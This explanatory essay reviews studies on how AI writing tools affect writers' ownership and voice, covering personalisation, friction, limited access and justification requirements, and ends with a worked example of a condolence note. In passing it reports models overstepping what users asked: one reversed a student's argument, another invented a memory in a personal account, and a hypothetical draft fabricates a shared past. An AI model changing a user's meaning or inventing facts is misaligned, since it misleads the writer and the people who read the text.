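|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Workload (1–7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Quality (1–7) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
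| Share of the text from AI | 31% | 28% | +5 percentage points |

People found writing with AI easier and made fewer edits, but they felt less ownership of the result, although they had written about 70% of it themselves. The proposals were slightly worse than the emails, while the differences for cover letters and personalisation were too small to be reliable.

Everyone wrote the email alone and the other two texts with AI, so the first two columns can't show how much of each difference AI caused. People may feel differently about an email and a product proposal even if they write both unaided. The comparison between Emma and the plain suggestions has the same problem. Ownership fell slightly less with Emma, but Emma helped only with cover letters, which might feel more personal anyway because they are about the writer.

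The experiment also didn't vary the editor's main features. Zhang and colleagues recommend short suggestions that appear only on request, partly because participants still felt some ownership of their texts. But no participants used longer or automatic suggestions, so the study can't show that the recommended kind preserved more ownership. The researchers acknowledge this and base their advice partly on earlier research.

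### Why personalisation helped in one study but not another

The evidence for personalisation is stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it or not and both groups wrote the same three texts. Those in the personalised group first submitted a short sample of their writing. GPT-4o summarised it as five characteristics, such as tone, formality and sentence structure, and the editor added these to its instructions for each suggestion. Personalisation raised ownership by 0.43 points, just under half the average drop in the AI-assisted tasks.

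Draxler and colleagues found no such benefit with postcards, and the simplest explanation is that their groups had only 15 people each, compared with about 88 in the newer study. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 15 people per group, the effect has to be about one standard deviation, which is very large, whereas with 88 about 0.4 standard deviations is enough. The postcard experiment could easily have missed a benefit of the size that Zhang and colleagues found.

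The studies also differed in how much participants contributed. The postcard writers contributed little, and a familiar style may not make up for that. Participants in the newer study wrote most of each text themselves, so they could notice whether a suggested sentence fitted the ones around it.

In the newer experiment, the personalised group may have felt more ownership because they expected the suggestions to sound like them. Only that group submitted a writing sample, whereas Draxler and colleagues told both groups in their study that the texts were personalised. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to collect samples from everyone and use only half of them.

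Hwang and colleagues had professional writers each use a personalised AI tool and a standard one, without knowing which was which. Most preferred the personalised tool, but on average they asked for suggestions equally often with both and accepted a similar share. Readers saw no difference in how well the two kinds of passage preserved the writer's voice. For four of the six writers whose work they read, they thought the passage written with the standard tool was more likely to have been written without AI.

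Personalisation may therefore change how writing with AI feels more than it changes the text. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the personalised texts were closer to people's own style. One of their examples of a good match is "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact." They contrast it with standard suggestions about an "innovative mindset", but either could appear in many cover letters. The personalised sentence was based on a sample from a personal statement for graduate school, which may already have sounded like that. If so, the sentence did match the writer's style, but many applicants share that style.

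People in the personalised group felt more ownership even though more of their text came from AI. This could mean that the suggestions expressed what they wanted to say, or that a familiar tone made them less critical. Several of the professionals feared the second, because they thought personalised suggestions would tempt writers to accept more. Experienced writers worried most about novices who had not yet developed a style. Two of the 19 accepted a much larger share of the personalised suggestions than of the standard ones (71% against 20%, and 67% against 41%).

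Some writers object to personalisation however well it works. A professional interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* said they would "feel a little violated" if AI trained itself on their style and tried to imitate it.

### Making AI less convenient

Personalisation raised ownership without adding to people's workload. In 2026, Joshi and Vogel tested a button and a slider that raised ownership by making short prompts tedious to send, but not everyone responded by writing more. With the button, 16 of the 29 participants added no words after first trying to send their prompt, and all but one of them had to wait. Another 12 added words, typically about 42.

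On a 100-point scale, the delay also raised the median rating of effort from 4 to 20 and of frustration from 1 to 10. These scores are low, but the participants were paid to use the interface, whereas someone with an email to send could switch to a faster chatbot.

Limiting access to AI is another way to make people do more of the work. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) had 24 students write about whether universities should encourage them to study what interests them or what leads to jobs. Eight wrote without AI, eight could send a chatbot three prompts and got answers of up to 100 words, and eight could use it without limits. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access.

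The difference is only three people. If the limit had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 31% of the time. The answers are also hard to interpret as a measure of ownership. The other six students in the unlimited group were unsure, and one student in the limited group said no. Some students may have been thinking about university rules rather than how they felt about the essay.

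The limited group's chatbot also had instructions to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas. Those instructions may have mattered more than the three-prompt limit, since students with unlimited access sent only 4.5 prompts on average. Two writing consultants gave the essays average scores for voice of 4.9 out of 5 without AI, 4.7 with limited access and 4.5 with unlimited access. This order fits the idea that AI weakens a writer's voice, but with eight essays per group it could easily be chance. Christenson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and it is mainly useful for suggesting a larger experiment that varies the number of prompts and the kind of answer separately.

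Both approaches add work before the model answers. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) instead added work when writers were deciding whether to use a suggestion. They point out that chatbots often list their proposed changes and then offer to make all of them. Writers can accept everything with one reply, but to choose among the changes they have to judge each one.

In their experiment, students in a data science course at an American university spent 20 minutes writing a proposal for a data analysis and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, irrelevant data, a faulty inference, and a structure that buried the main hypothesis under background information. The main comparison involved 129 students, some of whom had to justify each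 decision in writing.

| Suggestions accepted | No justification required | Justification required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

Having to give reasons seems to have made students more selective, because both figures would have fallen if they had only become more reluctant to accept suggestions. But it did not make them experts, and a student who doesn't know a theory can't tell that a chatbot has invented it. The students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their justifications were superficial.

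Tao and colleagues tested factual and logical judgement, not voice. Writers might be better at spotting wording that isn't theirs, because they know their own habits and intentions better than any expert. But the people who edited AI-written vows and apologies kept many of the chatbot's phrases. Having to explain why a sentence sounds like them might make such writers reconsider it, or they might just repeat a stock answer such as "sounds good".

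### What AI companies want their models to do

The writer's choices matter less if a model ignores them, for instance by changing an argument when someone asks only for better phrasing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to describe and train the character of its Claude models, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of its examples, a user wants to improve the flow of an essay. This user probably doesn't want radical changes, so "making substantive edits to content" would interpret the request too liberally.

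The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. For example, Claude may object to the way a user wants to fix a bug, but should then try to fix it that way. By the same reasoning, Claude could warn someone that an apology sounds cold, but should not soften it against their wishes. Claude should also follow preferences that people haven't stated, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. In a letter, that could mean keeping British spelling or short, blunt sentences.

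The approach in the essay example protects meaning better than style. A model can improve the flow by changing the rhythm of every sentence without changing the argument. That would satisfy an academic who cares mainly about the ideas, but not the novelist in Reza's study, for whom the rhythm is the contribution.

Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match these intentions. Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison in the essay on self-driving cars, which is the kind of change they tell Claude to avoid in the constitution.

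OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for how its models should behave and says such a framework needs to be clear and public. When a company publishes these expectations, users can hold it to them.

Writers can tell a model to preserve their voice, but this only partly worked in van Nuenen's tests. Reranking drafts reduced exaggerated opinions more than an instruction did. A narrow request, such as asking only for a list of unclear sentences, is probably safer than a broad request with a warning, because the model doesn't rewrite the text.

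### One condolence note, three ways

Suppose Mara hears that Tom, an old neighbour, has died, and wants to write about 60 words to his widow, Ruth. When Mara was a child, Tom repaired her bicycle every spring and refused to be paid. Then he tested it by riding it down the street, although it was far too small for him. She could use AI in any of these ways (the wording is invented):

| Use of AI | What Mara provides | What the note says about Tom |
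|---|---|---|
| Drafting the note | "Write to Ruth, her husband Tom died, he used to fix my bike" | "I will always treasure the afternoons Tom and I spent repairing my bicycle together." |
| Suggesting sentences in her style | An old letter as a sample, and the beginning of the note | "Tom fixed my bike every spring and never let me pay. His generosity meant more to me than he knew." |
| Commenting on her draft | The whole note, with a request not to rewrite it | "Tom fixed my bike every spring, then test-rode it down the street with his knees round his ears." |

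If the chatbot drafts the note, Mara will probably feel that little of it is hers. Her prompt has 13 words. In the first of Joshi and Vogel's 2026 experiments, people using the ordinary button typically wrote about that many and felt little ownership of the resulting stories. They could not edit the stories, so Mara might feel more ownership if she revised the note heavily. The study of vows and apologies suggests that even then the note would stay closer to the chatbot's style than to hers, although she might not notice.

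The draft also changes the facts by saying that Mara and Tom spent afternoons repairing the bicycle together. Tom did the repairs, and Mara collected the bicycle. GPT-5 mini similarly invented a memory when it expanded a student's account of a car accident. Mara may keep the sentence because it is affectionate and nearly true, but Ruth might know it never happened.

With personalised suggestions, about a third of Mara's note, or roughly 20 words, might come from the AI if she accepts as much as participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did. Their results suggest she would feel perhaps half a point less ownership on a seven-point scale than if she had written alone. This estimate is rough because the study did not test condolence notes or include an unaided version of the same task. The first sentence sounds like her, but the second could be about anyone's generous neighbour, even if the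 program has copied her preference for short sentences.

Everything in this version is true, but it leaves out the test ride. When Mara paused after "never let me pay" and asked for help, the suggestion about generosity gave her an easy way to finish. The same may have happened to some of the Indian participants who wrote about festivals with autocomplete and included fewer details of their own. Mara might agree with every word of the note without realising that she had been about to say something else.

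If Mara writes the draft herself and asks the chatbot only for comments, the style will be almost entirely hers, and her sense of ownership should be close to what it would be without AI. The best evidence for this is indirect. People who used the chatbot lightly for their essays about money and happiness gave ratings similar to those of people who wrote alone, but they had chosen to use it lightly, so other differences between the groups could explain the ratings. None of these studies compared AI comments with no AI at all. This method also takes the most effort, and if Mara can't face a blank page, she may send nothing. She could instead start by asking the chatbot for questions, such as what she remembers Tom doing, and answer them in her own words.

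The chatbot's comments can still change what Mara says. It might warn that "knees round his ears" could seem disrespectful to a grieving widow. That would be reasonable for a stranger, but the chatbot hasn't been told that Ruth used to stand at the window and laugh. If Mara has to write down a reason for accepting or rejecting the comment, as the students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues did, she may remember Ruth laughing and keep the line. If she defers to the chatbot and cuts the line, the note will lose its most personal detail, even though the AI wrote none of it.
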